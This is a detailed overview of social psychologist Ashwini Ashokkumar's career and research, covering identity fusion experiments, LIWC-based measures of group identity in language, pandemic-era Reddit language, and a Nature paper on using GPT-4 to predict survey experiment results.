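# Ashwini Ashokkumar: career and research, from language and group identity to predicting experiments with language models

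## Training, posts and first research on group loyalty

Ashwini Ashokkumar is a social psychologist and assistant professor at Harvard University who studies how people's identities shape their politics and language. In July 2026, the journal *Nature* published *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, in which Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to forecast the results of experiments on people.

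### Career

Ashokkumar received a PhD in psychology from the University of Texas at Austin in 2021. Ashokkumar then held a postdoctoral fellowship in Willer's Polarization and Social Change Lab at Stanford University and was an assistant professor of psychology at New York University before moving to Harvard. Harvard University's profile *Ashwini Ashokkumar* gives this order but dates only the doctorate. An advertisement headed *Postdoctoral Fellow in Psychology*, with an April 30 deadline, invited applicants to join Ashokkumar's Harvard lab in the fall of 2025, so Harvard had appointed Ashokkumar by about that spring. The Stanford and New York posts therefore fit into the roughly four years after the doctorate. The lab's questions include how identities show in people's language and what leads people to voice an opinion in public or keep it to themselves, according to the advertisement.

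Ashokkumar wrote papers with two senior psychologists at Texas, William Swann and James Pennebaker. Swann co-wrote both studies described below. Pennebaker developed LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that reports the share of a text's words that fall into psychological categories, and Pennebaker's curriculum vitae (2026) lists Ashokkumar as one of five authors of its 2022 version. All three also worked with Sanaz Talaifar, F. N. Medrano and D. S. Yeager on a 2021 paper about fusion with a university and whether students stay enrolled, which is listed in Neurotree's *Ashwini Ashokkumar*. Neither the Harvard profile nor the acknowledgements of the 2019 paper with Swann names a doctoral supervisor.

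Stanford PACS's profile *Ashwini Ashokkumar*, from the end of the Texas years, describes two interests: how people become deeply connected with political groups and ideologies, and how they then maintain and protect those identities. The two early papers with Swann deal mainly with the second.

### Identity fusion

Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree with statements such as "I am one with America", and averaging the ratings. The same scale can measure fusion with a political party or a cause such as gun control. According to fusion theory, the group is a core part of who strongly fused people are, so a threat to it feels like a threat to themselves. The theory therefore predicts that they will be more willing than others to make sacrifices for the group, or to do things for it that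 they would otherwise think wrong.

In both papers, "strongly fused" means scoring one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the average. Party supporters in these samples averaged about 4 on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. So a strongly fused Democrat or Republican scores a little over 5 and agrees only moderately with the statements.

### Denouncing or protecting a wrongdoer

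Earlier studies disagreed about how people react when a member of their own group behaves immorally. Some found that people excuse the offender, while others found a "black sheep effect", in which people condemn the offender more harshly than they would an outsider. Ashokkumar, Galaif and Swann (2019), in *Tribalism can corrupt*, proposed that both reactions can serve the group's reputation, and that the choice between them depends on whether outsiders already know about the offence. A public denunciation distances the group from the offender if outsiders know, but spreads the scandal if they don't.

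To test this, the researchers ran four studies with five samples of Democratic and Republican supporters in the United States. Participants read an invented story about a politician of their own party who had committed tax fraud. In the "public" version, the media had already reported the fraud widely, while in the "private" version, only the reader had seen the evidence. They chose tax fraud because most people think it is wrong, but not so abhorrent that everyone reacts the same way, and because it can plausibly stay secret.

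The first study ran in July 2018 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers kept 347 of 444 recruits after removing foreign, unintelligible and inattentive responses. Participants all imagined that their party had chosen them to make decisions on its behalf. After a private offence, they favoured a private reprimand (5.03 on a seven-point scale) over public punishment (4.20). Support for public punishment was higher after a public offence, at 4.77.

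Participants in the next two samples, of 520 and 446 people, held no such position, and the general preference for matching punishment to publicity disappeared. But the more fused participants were with the party, the more they wanted it to punish a publicly known offender in public. This link was weaker or absent when the offence was secret. Fused participants' own willingness to report the politician to federal agents did not follow the same pattern. Ashokkumar and colleagues read this as a sign that reputation was at stake, since a denunciation helps the party's image most when it comes from the party itself.

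In the third study, a randomly chosen half of the 936 participants were told that they could decide for the party. They supported public punishment more after a public offence (5.27) than after a private one (4.70), while the other half showed no reliable difference. The fourth study, with 678 people recruited through the site Prolific, replicated this result and also measured how much participants wanted to protect the party's image. Authority increased this desire, and people who felt it strongly distinguished more sharply between public and private offences. Participants judged the fraud equally immoral whether it was public or private, which counts against the simpler explanation that a public crime seems worse.

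In the fourth study, fusion made no significant difference to how far people distinguished public from private offences. The researchers speculated that the new question about immorality had made fused participants think about general moral principles. When the researchers pooled all 2,808 participants, the effect reappeared but was small. Strongly fused people supported public punishment about a fifth of a standard deviation more after a public offence than after a private one, while weakly fused people showed no difference.

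The link between fusion and hiding evidence was more consistent. In every sample where the researchers asked, fused participants were more willing to destroy or tamper with incriminating documents, or to urge the party to do so. Contrary to prediction, it did not matter whether the fraud was already public. However, few participants were very willing to hide evidence themselves. In the second study's first sample, 69 per cent gave the lowest possible rating to destroying evidence, and in its other sample 49 per cent did so for tampering. In *Why Do Groups Protect Immoral Group Members*, an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers suggested that putting the group above moral principles might explain why offences such as those at Penn State often go unreported, which is a large extrapolation from ratings of an imaginary tax fraud.

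In the last two studies, the researchers randomly assigned who had authority, so the difference it made is a causal result, though only about answers to a story. They did not assign fusion, and people who feel one with their party may differ from other supporters in many ways, any of which could make them protective. The wish to protect the party's image has the same limitation, because the researchers only measured it. They also acknowledged that some participants may simply have given the answer they thought a good party member should give.

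### Deleting the other side's comments

The next paper, *Censoring Political Opposition Online* (2020), came closer to measuring behaviour than a questionnaire asking people what they would do in an imagined scandal. In it, Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues asked whether people who moderate a forum remove comments because of the side the comments take. The eight researchers, including Swann, worked at universities in the United States, Chile, Britain and Spain.

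Each of the three studies had two sessions. In the first session, participants stated their position on abortion or guns and completed the fusion scale for that cause. About two weeks later, the researchers offered them what looked like an unrelated job, helping the administrators of an online forum remove inappropriate comments. Participants read 40 comments in the first study and 28 in each of the others, and chose whether to keep or delete each one. Separating the sessions was sensible because a person who has just ticked "I am one with the pro-choice position" might delete opposing comments merely to be consistent.

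The table gives the share of comments that participants deleted, first among those opposing their cause and then among those supporting it.

| Study | All participants | Strongly fused | Weakly fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, 2017 (223 people) | 25.6% / 20.4% | 29.6% / 15.8% | 20.7% / 20.4% |
| Abortion, 2019 (540 people) | 32.4% / 20.6% | 36.4% / 18.7% | 29.5% / 21.3% |
| Guns, 2020 (371 people) | 37.0% / 27.9% | 41.5% / 28.6% | 35.9% / 29.5% |

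Overall, participants in every study deleted a larger share of opposing comments than of comments that agreed with them, by 5 to 12 percentage points. The gap was 13 to 18 points among strongly fused people and ranged from almost zero to about 8 among weakly fused people. Neither political camp was consistently more biased. Opponents of abortion were more biased in the first study, the two sides were about equal in the second, and supporters of gun control were more biased in the third. Ashokkumar and colleagues suggested that bias rises in whichever camp feels threatened at the time. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

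These results might have arisen because the opposing comments happened to be ruder. The second study therefore balanced offensive and inoffensive comments on each side, and the third used two versions of every comment, one with insults and one without. Fusion was still associated with biased deletion among the inoffensive comments. The authors called this striking, but participants deleted only 6 to 7 per cent of inoffensive comments overall, compared with 47 to 58 per cent of offensive ones.

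The bias extended only weakly to the people behind the comments. In the second study, 21 per cent of participants voted to ban the user who posted the opposing comments, compared with 15 per cent for the user on their own side. Fusion did not reliably widen that gap, and in the third study the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

It is also doubtful how much of the result is specific to fusion. In the second and third studies, the researchers measured six other things, including how certain people were of their opinion, how far it rested on moral conviction, and how much they identified with fellow supporters. Each one also predicted biased deletion, and certainty did so slightly better than fusion in both studies. The safest reading is that people who care a great deal about a cause, in any of several overlapping senses, moderate less even-handedly. The researchers similarly attributed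 the bias to a combination of identity-related processes.

As in the 2019 paper, the researchers measured identity rather than assigning it, so the two-week gap shows only that fusion came first. The participants were paid online workers with no community of their own to run, and the researchers had told them to look for inappropriate posts. Some doubted that the forum was real, although average doubt was below the midpoint of the scale. The studies did not measure whether biased moderation creates echo chambers and feeds polarization, which is the paper's larger concern. In *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet*, published in Nautilus, Jesse Singal reported the findings with interest but called them circumstantial evidence that strongly fused people find opposing ideas threatening.

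### Experiments and language models

The 2019 studies are survey experiments, which randomly assign people to read different texts and compare their answers to the same question. One group reads that the media have reported the politician's fraud, and another reads that nobody else knows about it. Both groups then say whether the party should go to the authorities. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average except for the text they read, so if their answers differ by too much to be chance, the text must have caused the difference.

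The treatment effect is the average outcome among people given a treatment minus the average among people given the comparison condition. In the third study of 2019, participants with authority averaged 5.27 on a seven-point scale after the public version and 4.70 after the private one, so the treatment effect of the public version was 0.57 points.

Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of values rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to 1. In the second moderation study, fusion and the deletion of opposing comments correlated at only 0.11, so a person's fusion score poorly predicted how much that person would delete. Correlation does not measure whether the values match in absolute size. If a forecaster predicts that three texts will shift opinion by 2, 4 and 6 points, and the real shifts are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1 even though every forecast is double the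 real shift.

A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. It will continue the words "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It can also estimate how a 60-year-old Republican from Ohio would answer on the seven-point scale if it is given that description, the story of the tax fraud and the question about punishment. Experiments on real people take a lot of time and money, as the economist Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes in an article on the *Nature* paper. A program that could predict their results would help researchers decide which ones to run.

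## Reading group identity from the words people use

In the fusion studies, the researchers asked people how attached they were to a group. Ashokkumar and Pennebaker later tried to infer this from what people write. If this works reliably, researchers can study online groups whose members will never fill in a questionnaire.

### Counting words with LIWC

LIWC compares each word of a text with word lists, called dictionaries, and reports the percentage of words on each list. The invented sentence "We sing together and I think of home" has eight words. "We" and "together" are affiliation words, so the sentence scores 25 per cent for affiliation. "Think" is a cognitive processing word and "I" is a first-person singular pronoun, so those categories score 12.5 per cent each. LIWC has several dozen categories, covering grammar, psychology and topics, according to *Tracking Mental Health Risks and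 Coping Strategies in Healthcare Workers' Online Conversations* (Ireland, Adams and Farrell, 2022). In the *Nature* paper's simulations, by contrast, a language model estimates answers that nobody has yet given.

The method is fast, and two researchers with the same dictionaries will get the same numbers. But it ignores context and how words combine. "We are not together any more" counts toward both "we" and "together", and a sarcastic "I just love this family" counts as affection. "Know" is a cognitive processing word, so "I know God loves me" adds to the same total as "I don't know if there is a God". Ireland and colleagues, who work at the text analysis company Receptiviti, supplemented LIWC with a program that adjusts the weight of an emotion word when a negation or an intensifier stands next to it. This corrects some of the errors, but sarcasm often has no such marker. In a large collection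 of texts, many mistakes will cancel out, unless one of the groups being compared is more sarcastic than the other.

Ashokkumar is second author of the manual for the 2022 version, *The development and psychometric properties of LIWC-22*, with Ryan Boyd, Sarah Seraj and Pennebaker, according to LIWC's website. Such manuals give example words and statistical norms for each category, and researchers need the norms to judge whether a score is unusual. That year Ashokkumar also co-wrote a handbook chapter on text analysis methods for psychologists with Brendan Kennedy, Boyd and Morteza Dehghani, which LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench* recommends as further reading.

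Hunter and Grant object in *Is LIWC reliable efficient and effective* that almost all direct evaluations of LIWC come from its originators and proponents. The same concern applies to the identity research, since Pennebaker developed LIWC and Ashokkumar helped document it. Independent tests of their identity measure therefore deserve particular attention.

### From four markers to two

In *Tracking group identity through natural language within groups*, Ashokkumar and Pennebaker (2022) started with four expectations based on earlier theory. People with a strong group identity should use more affiliation words, because they feel close to other members. They should use fewer I-words, such as "I" and "me", because the group partly eclipses the personal self. They should also use fewer cognitive processing words, such as "because", "think" and "maybe", which are common when people are working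 through something unresolved. And they should write more, because the group interests them.

To test this, the researchers recruited three samples of US residents on Mechanical Turk. Participants wrote for six to eight minutes about their relationship with America, their religion or their college. Then they completed the identity fusion scale and rated their willingness to help the group, for example by giving blood to an injured fellow student. The researchers analyzed the essays with LIWC2015, the version before LIWC-22. The table shows how each marker correlated with fusion.

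| Subject of essay | Affiliation | Cognitive processing | I-words | Word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America (247 people) | 0.19 | -0.14 | 0.00 | -0.16 |
| Religion (372 people) | 0.14 | -0.31 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| College (250 people) | 0.25 | -0.17 | 0.09 | -0.19 |

Affiliation and cognitive processing were related to fusion in the expected direction every time. I-words were not reliably related to fusion, and people who felt less fused with their country or college actually wrote more. Ashokkumar and Pennebaker suspected that some of these people were venting. Several were disappointed with college, and others were unhappy about the 2016 election. The result for I-words may have arisen because the instructions affected how people wrote, or because the personal self stays active when people think about their group, as fusion theory holds. The researchers offered both explanations after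 seeing the results.

They combined the two successful markers into an index of "unquestioning affiliation":

unquestioning affiliation = z(affiliation) − z(cognitive processing)

Here z is a text's distance from the sample average, in standard deviations. Suppose an essay is one standard deviation above average in affiliation words (+1) and half a standard deviation below average in cognitive processing words (-0.5). Its score is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. An essay with an average share of affiliation words and very few cognitive processing words (-1.5) would get the same score, even though it expresses no special warmth. The score also depends on the other texts in the sample, so a text can't be scored on its own, and the same essay could score high among lukewarm church members and low among devout ones.

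### How well the index matches what people report

In the three samples, the index had correlations of 0.21 to 0.31 with fusion and with willingness to help the group, which means it shared about 4 to 10 per cent of its variation with each. The association held when the researchers controlled for gender, race, age, education and political orientation. However, they had chosen the two markers because they worked in these same samples, so the figures probably overstate the correlations slightly.

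The index is also noisy. Its split-half reliabilities, which measure how well scores from two halves of the material agree, were 0.47, 0.56 and 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On the usual interpretation, about half of the variation in scores is noise. This noise weakens correlations. If reliability is 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.25 would be about 0.35 with a noise-free index. The link between language and identity may therefore be stronger than the observed correlations, but one essay is still a poor measure of one person's identity, and averages over thousands of people are much more reliable.

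An undergraduate assistant who had read about fusion theory, but did not know the hypothesis, judged strength of identity more accurately than the index did. The assistant rated 97 of the college essays, and these ratings correlated at 0.60 with the writers' self-reports. Wright, An and Ahn (2025), in *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, reanalysed the essays using rank correlations, which depend on the order of scores rather than their size. On the same 97 essays, the correlation was 0.63 for the assistant and 0.40 for the index. Across all 871 essays that they used, it was 0.28 for the index.

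Wright and colleagues concluded that the index is unreliable on its own as a measure of fusion. They were promoting a competing measure, CLIFS, which reached 0.69 on the 97 essays. CLIFS uses a language model to estimate, among other things, how interchangeable words for the self and words for the group are in a text. It had the advantage of being trained on other essays from the same study, while the index only subtracts one word count from another. CLIFS also includes those two word counts, which were the most important of its easily interpreted features.

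In *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence*, Wright, Lane and Shults (2026) later tested both measures outside the United States, using written accounts of religious experiences from Britain and Singapore and interviews with 33 churchgoers in Singapore. The index had a statistically significant correlation with fusion in only one of eight analyses (0.36), while CLIFS did in all eight. This gives little reason to trust the index in other countries, but it doesn't prove that the index fails there, because the six analyses of written accounts included only 21 to 58 people each. In samples that small, correlations as modest as those in the original study would often not be statistically significant.

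### Which students stay enrolled

Ashokkumar and Pennebaker next tested the index on people who had not been asked to write about a group. Students in an online introductory psychology course at a large university had written down their thoughts as they came, in essays averaging 709 words. About two months later, they completed the fusion scale for their university, and about a year later the researchers checked whether they were still enrolled. The paper's abstract gives 2,161 students, but its methods section gives 1,520, or 1,512 after exclusions. This report uses 1,512 because it matches the reported statistics.

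The index correlated with fusion at only 0.11, meaning the two shared about 1 per cent of their variation. A drop was to be expected, since the essays could be about anything and the questionnaire came two months later. This is still the fairer test, because the researchers had chosen the formula beforehand.

Students who scored higher on the index were also more likely to stay enrolled. A year later, 95.09 per cent of students who scored more than one standard deviation above average were still enrolled, compared with 89.64 per cent of those more than one standard deviation below. Each extra point on the index was associated with about 19 per cent higher odds of staying (odds ratio 1.19, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.05 to 1.36). Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving. When the researchers added control variables, the odds ratio was 1.18.

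About 5 per cent of high scorers left the university, compared with about 10 per cent of low scorers. That difference matters to a university planning its student numbers, but the index would be a poor way to identify individuals at risk of leaving, since about nine in ten of the students it flagged would have stayed anyway. It is also unclear whether the index measured identity here. People use more cognitive processing words when something in their lives is unresolved, so a student struggling with money, illness or coursework might score low and later leave, however attached they felt to the university.

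### Joining and leaving political forums

The largest study used comments from two Reddit communities, *The_Donald* and *hillaryclinton*, for supporters of the two main candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. After removing bots, texts not in English and texts under 25 words, Ashokkumar and Pennebaker had 244,681 people from the Trump community and 26,103 from the Clinton one. They combined each person's posts from a single day into one text and scored it. They compared each text only with others from the same date, so that a dramatic day in the campaign would not distort the results.

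More than half of the members posted on only a couple of days. Those who posted on 41 or more days scored higher on average than those who posted on one to five, by 0.28 standard deviations in the Trump community and 0.23 in the Clinton community. On their first day, these long-term members were already ahead by 0.21 and 0.14. In the Trump community, people who scored in the top third on their first day were later active for about 6.8 more days than people in the bottom third. These patterns held when the researchers controlled for how active people were elsewhere on Reddit, and they also appeared among supporters of Bernie Sanders.

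Part of this pattern may come from Trump's opponents, whom a forum for his supporters also attracts and who may leave after arguing. They would probably write "we" less often and question more, so their low scores would reflect which side they were on rather than how strongly supporters identified with the forum.

The second analysis is less exposed to this problem because it followed the same people over time and included only those who had posted on at least ten days. Their scores rose over their first days in the group and fell as their last day approached. The changes were tiny. In the Trump community, scores rose by about 0.01 per active day after joining and fell by about 0.005 per active day before leaving. In both communities, time explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores. With around 50,000 people in the Trump analyses, even changes this small are very unlikely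 to be due to chance. Ashokkumar and Pennebaker argue that small effects are normal in noisy, real-world data, and that large samples show them to be reliable. This is fair, but a reliable effect can still be too small to notice in any one person.

The changes are harder to interpret because nobody asked the Reddit users how they felt. Newcomers might grow more attached to the group, or they might just pick up its way of talking. An experiment could help to separate the two. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology* (Levine, 2025) describes research in which Koschate and colleagues used writing style to detect whether people on the British parenting site Mumsnet were writing as parents or as feminists. They then checked the method in an experiment that brought one of those identities to mind. Ashokkumar and Pennebaker ran no comparable experiment. The Mumsnet method also detects which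 identity is active, while unquestioning affiliation is meant to measure how strong an identity is.

The researchers named two situations in which the index could mislead. Some groups, such as communities of scientists, exist to question things. When a group is under threat, its most committed members may question it most, out of concern for it. The researchers also suggested using the index on conversations within extremist groups, even though such groups are often under threat. Such uses also pose a privacy problem. The researchers acknowledged the risks to users, and Levine regards the defence that online posts are already public as discredited.

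### Language at the start of the pandemic

Ashokkumar and Pennebaker had already used LIWC on Reddit to track how people responded to the coronavirus pandemic. Just before the University of Texas closed in March 2020, Pennebaker asked the students in the lab whether they wanted to study its psychological effects, and Ashokkumar volunteered, according to Texas Connect's *The psychology of a pandemic*. By March 17 the two had released a questionnaire that invited people to write freely about the outbreak, and more than 20,000 people had responded by the end of the year. They also collected comments from Reddit forums devoted to large American cities.

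The resulting paper, *Social media conversations reveal large psychological shifts*, appeared in *Science Advances* in 2021. It combined survey data with comments from 18 city forums, concentrated on March to May 2020, and compared the language with the previous year's. According to Ireland and colleagues' summary, anxious language rose sharply in March, while positive emotion, anger and analytic language fell. People also mentioned their families more and their friends less. After about six weeks the changes levelled off, but language remained different from the year before. Ireland and colleagues note that language usually returns to normal within four to six weeks of a sudden disaster, such as the September 11 attacks.

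Survey respondents felt closer to their families than before the pandemic and less connected to their friends, city and country, according to early results in UT Austin's *Drastic Changes in Social Lives Raise Future Mental Health Concerns* (2020). These results support the Reddit finding, which is ambiguous by itself because people shut in with their families have more to say about them, whether or not they feel closer. Nearly a third of respondents also reported some depression. Ashokkumar's explanation was that people normally cope with a disaster by coming together, which an infectious disease prevented.

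*The psychological impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on business leadership* notes in its summary of the findings that cognitive processing words also increased. In the identity index, more of these words means a weaker attachment to the group, but in a city forum in March 2020 they more plausibly meant that people were trying to understand a frightening and unfamiliar situation. Analytic language dropped, but LIWC measures how logically and formally people write, not how well they reason, so the drop isn't direct evidence for Pennebaker's remark to Texas Connect that "when we're under a lot of stress, we get stupid".

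The paper's full title describes the shifts as "caused" by the onset of COVID-19, which is a reasonable inference for March 2020. The changes were abrupt and coincided with the arrival of the virus and the lockdowns, and the comparison with the previous year makes a seasonal pattern unlikely. Massell, Lieb and colleagues (2022), in *Fluctuations of psychological states on Twitter before and during COVID-19*, found a similar contrast among 4,735 Twitter users in London and New York, whose language fluctuated heavily in 2020 but not in 2019. They too saw anxiety rise around the first lockdowns, but they also found that anger rose, whereas on Reddit it had fallen in March. The platforms, the cities or the exact weeks might explain the difference.

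There was no similar country without a pandemic to serve as a comparison group, and a forum's average language can change because different people start posting. Later changes are also harder to attribute to the pandemic. Ashokkumar said in 2021 that it had become difficult to trace the origin of emotions such as anxiety and anger, because the Black Lives Matter protests and the presidential election had probably contributed to them.

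In *Analysis of social media language reveals the psychological interaction* (2025), Mesquiti, Seraj and five colleagues, including Ashokkumar and Pennebaker, examined the pandemic, the 2020 protests and the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. They used about 45 million Reddit comments from 2.45 million people, along with 889,402 news headlines. After each event, they found significant shifts in anxious and angry language and in how often people wrote "I" and "we".

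## Predicting experiments by simulating the participants

LIWC can only analyse text that people have already written. For the *Nature* paper, Ashokkumar and three co-authors asked GPT-4 to estimate how people would answer in experiments, then compared its estimates with real participants' answers. The four first circulated their results in an August 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The working paper listed Hewitt before Ashokkumar. The 2026 version lists Ashokkumar first, and Willer's publication list marks both names with an asterisk, which usually means equal contribution. Hewitt is a senior research fellow at Stanford PACS, according to Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* (2025).

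The *Nature* paper covers 70 survey experiments with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but the predicted effects were roughly twice as large as the real ones. Correlations were lower in a second archive, which contained 15 megastudies.

### From a profile to a predicted effect

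The researchers collected preregistered experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. Preregistration means the original investigators recorded their plans before seeing the data, which makes it harder to report only the comparisons that worked. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the experiments came from Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a programme that runs survey experiments for researchers.

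For each simulated participant, GPT-4 received a demographic profile, the text that participants in one condition had read, and the outcome question. It then estimated how such a person would answer. The researchers repeated this with many profiles, to imitate a representative sample, and with many wordings of the prompt, because a small change in wording can change an LLM's answer. Then they averaged the answers in each condition and subtracted:

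predicted effect = average simulated answer after the treatment − average simulated answer in the control condition

In the 2019 tax fraud experiment, the real effect was 0.57 points. If, for example, GPT-4's simulated participants averaged 5.9 after the public version and 4.8 after the private one, the predicted effect would be 1.1 points, which is in the right direction but nearly twice the real size. The researchers use the two averages to infer which version will have more influence, without asking GPT-4 directly.

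They compared each prediction with the effect in the human data, which they re-estimated from the original responses. This let them analyse all 70 experiments in the same way and include those that were never published.

### Effects and survey answers

This method is a form of silicon sampling, which uses simulated participants in place of, or alongside, human respondents. Recht (2026) summarizes the reasoning in *Frontiers in Making up People* as the idea that if LLMs are indistinguishable from people in conversation, researchers can question them instead. Recht doesn't understand why anyone finds this a good idea. But Recht distinguishes measuring something that exists now, such as public opinion, from forecasting an outcome that can later be checked, and sees nothing wrong with using models for forecasts. Predicting an experiment is a forecast, because researchers can run the experiment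 and check the prediction.

Predicting an experiment's effect is also different from predicting people's answers. In the invented example below, people either read a message about a new tax or read nothing, and then say whether they support the tax.

| | Support without the message | Support with the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Model A | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
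| Model B | 42% | 43% | 1 point |

Model A would be very inaccurate as an opinion poll because it overstates support by 15 points in both conditions. But the two errors cancel when one condition is subtracted from the other, so it predicts the effect exactly. Model B is within two points of the truth in both conditions but misses four-fifths of the effect.

Poor results in polling therefore don't prove that LLMs will fail to predict experiments. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Such errors matter less for an average effect if they are similar in both conditions. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reported that digital twins, which are simulations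 of particular individuals, do not yet reproduce those individuals' views. The method in the *Nature* paper uses only averages, where many individual errors cancel, so it doesn't need to reproduce each person's views.

Good results in polling are equally weak evidence. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this argument. It tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models by giving them a person's background and earlier questionnaire answers and having them complete a survey as that person would. A model can do this convincingly and still behave like Model B. The only direct test is to compare predicted effects with real ones, as Ashokkumar and the other researchers did.

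### Accuracy compared with human forecasters

In the 2024 working paper, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, so the two shared about 72 per cent of their variation. Lay people's pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual effects, or about 62 per cent shared variation. This is a demanding comparison, because an average of many guesses is usually more accurate than a typical single guess.

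The working paper described GPT-4 as "equaling or surpassing" human forecasters, whereas the *Nature* paper claims only similar accuracy. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. GPT-4 and the human forecasters must therefore have made partly different mistakes, since averaging identical mistakes would not improve accuracy.

The two versions also differ in the amount of data.

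| | Working paper, August 2024 | *Nature*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments | 70 | 70 |
| Treatment effects | 476 | 469 |
| Participants | 105,165 | 119,330 |
| Megastudies | 9 | 15 |
| Effects in the megastudies | 346 | 606 |

For the *Nature* version, the researchers also surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks. Its abstract states that GPT-4 overestimated effects, which the 2024 abstract did not mention.

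The 469 effects provide less evidence than 469 separate experiments would. Each experiment contributed almost seven effects on average, and effects from one experiment often share a control group, a topic or an outcome question. If GPT-4 is accurate on a topic, it may predict several related effects correctly.

### Right order, wrong size

Correlation ignores absolute size, so a model can have a perfect correlation of 1 even if it predicts every effect to be twice as large as it really is. Such a model would correctly pick the strongest of several messages, but anyone using it to decide whether that message was worth its cost would expect twice the real benefit.

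GPT-4's errors roughly fit this pattern. In the working paper, multiplying every prediction by 0.56 gave the best match to the real effects, so a predicted effect of 10 points became 5.6. This cut the typical error from 10.9 to 5.3 percentage points. The correlation stayed at 0.85, because multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number doesn't change it.

An error of 5.3 percentage points is still large for many experiments. The effect in the tax fraud study was 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 9.5 per cent of the scale's range. A prediction that missed by 5.3 percentage points would put it at about 4 or about 15 per cent. Some of the remaining error comes from the human data, since even a large experiment measures an effect imprecisely, but rescaling can't correct a prediction that puts two messages in the wrong order.

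The correction also depends on past experiments with human participants, because researchers can calculate the factor only by comparing predictions with real results. A factor from American survey experiments may be wrong for another country, another kind of outcome or another model. Researchers who plan an experiment using uncorrected predictions may recruit too few participants. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who expects double the true effect will recruit only a quarter of the people required.

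It is less clear why GPT-4 overestimates effects. One possible reason is that real participants skim, misread or forget a text before they reach the question, which weakens its effect, while GPT-4 answers for a simulated participant from a prompt that contains the whole text. The high correlation neither supports nor excludes this explanation.

### The possibility of memorised results

GPT-4's training data may have included articles about some of these experiments. If GPT-4 was only repeating published results, its accuracy would not show that it could predict new ones. The researchers therefore looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted publicly by the cutoff date of GPT-4's training data.

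In the working paper, the correlation for unpublished studies was 0.90, slightly above the 0.85 for the whole archive. The *Nature* paper also reports that correlations remained high for studies that were not public by the cutoff. These results are strong evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, since GPT-4 should then have done clearly worse on results it could not have read. The unpublished studies were different experiments and may have been easier to predict, so the higher figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 predicts unpublished work better in general.

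This check can't rule out a more indirect kind of help. GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of many earlier experiments on subjects such as immigration or partisanship, and a new experiment on the same subject will often turn out much like the old ones. Human experts use the same kind of knowledge, so using it is legitimate. But relying on it means that accuracy could fall for treatments unlike any that researchers have tried before, where reliable predictions would be most valuable.

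### Megastudies and field experiments

A megastudy compares the effects of many treatments on the same outcome. Ashokkumar is second author of one, *A Registered Report Megastudy on the Persuasiveness of the Most-Cited Climate Messages*, which appeared in *Nature Climate Change* in 2026, according to Willer's publication list. Megastudies are a good test for a forecasting method because their organisers want to know which of many plausible messages works best.

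GPT-4 was much less accurate here. In the working paper, the correlation was 0.47 for megastudies that used surveys (about 22 per cent of shared variation) and 0.27 for those in the field, where researchers measure what people do in everyday life (about 7 per cent). Correlations were again lower in the larger *Nature* archive than in the main archive, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

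Part of the drop is expected, given how megastudies are designed. The main archive includes experiments on many topics, and a forecaster can achieve a high correlation by distinguishing treatments with large effects from those with almost none. In a megastudy, all the treatments target the same outcome, and their effects may be similar. If ten messages have true effects between 1 and 3 points, and chance shifts each measured effect by about a point, even predictions that matched the true effects exactly would not correlate perfectly with the measured ones.

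The experts' results suggest that the task itself is hard, since they faced the same noisy data. Even if experts would do no better, a weak forecast from GPT-4 is little help to a charity choosing among 20 messages, though it may still beat choosing at random.

Field experiments are also harder to predict because survey participants answer immediately after the treatment, while whether someone gets vaccinated also depends on memory, travel, work and the weather. *The AI interviewer* cites an accuracy of about 78 per cent for LLM predictions of 276 field experiments in economics. That figure can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.27, because a model can often be right about an experiment's overall result and still be poor at ranking the sizes of many similar effects.

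### Demographic groups

Bickley reports that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups, with some differences in accuracy in favour of white and Republican samples. Sample size could explain part of the racial difference. White participants outnumber others in a representative American sample, so experiments measure effects on them more precisely, and precise measurements are easier to match. That explanation works less well for Republicans, who do not similarly outnumber Democrats.

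GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how a treatment's effect differs between groups, such as genders or ethnicities. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* lists the low correlations for these differences among the main limits of the 2024 results.

A model can predict effects accurately within each group and still miss the differences between groups. Suppose three messages raise support by 2, 5 and 9 points among women and by 3, 4 and 10 points among men. If a model ignores gender and predicts 2, 5 and 9 for everyone, its predictions will have a correlation of 1 with the effects among women and 0.95 with those among men. But it will predict no difference between women and men for any message, even though men respond more to the first and third messages and women respond more to the second.

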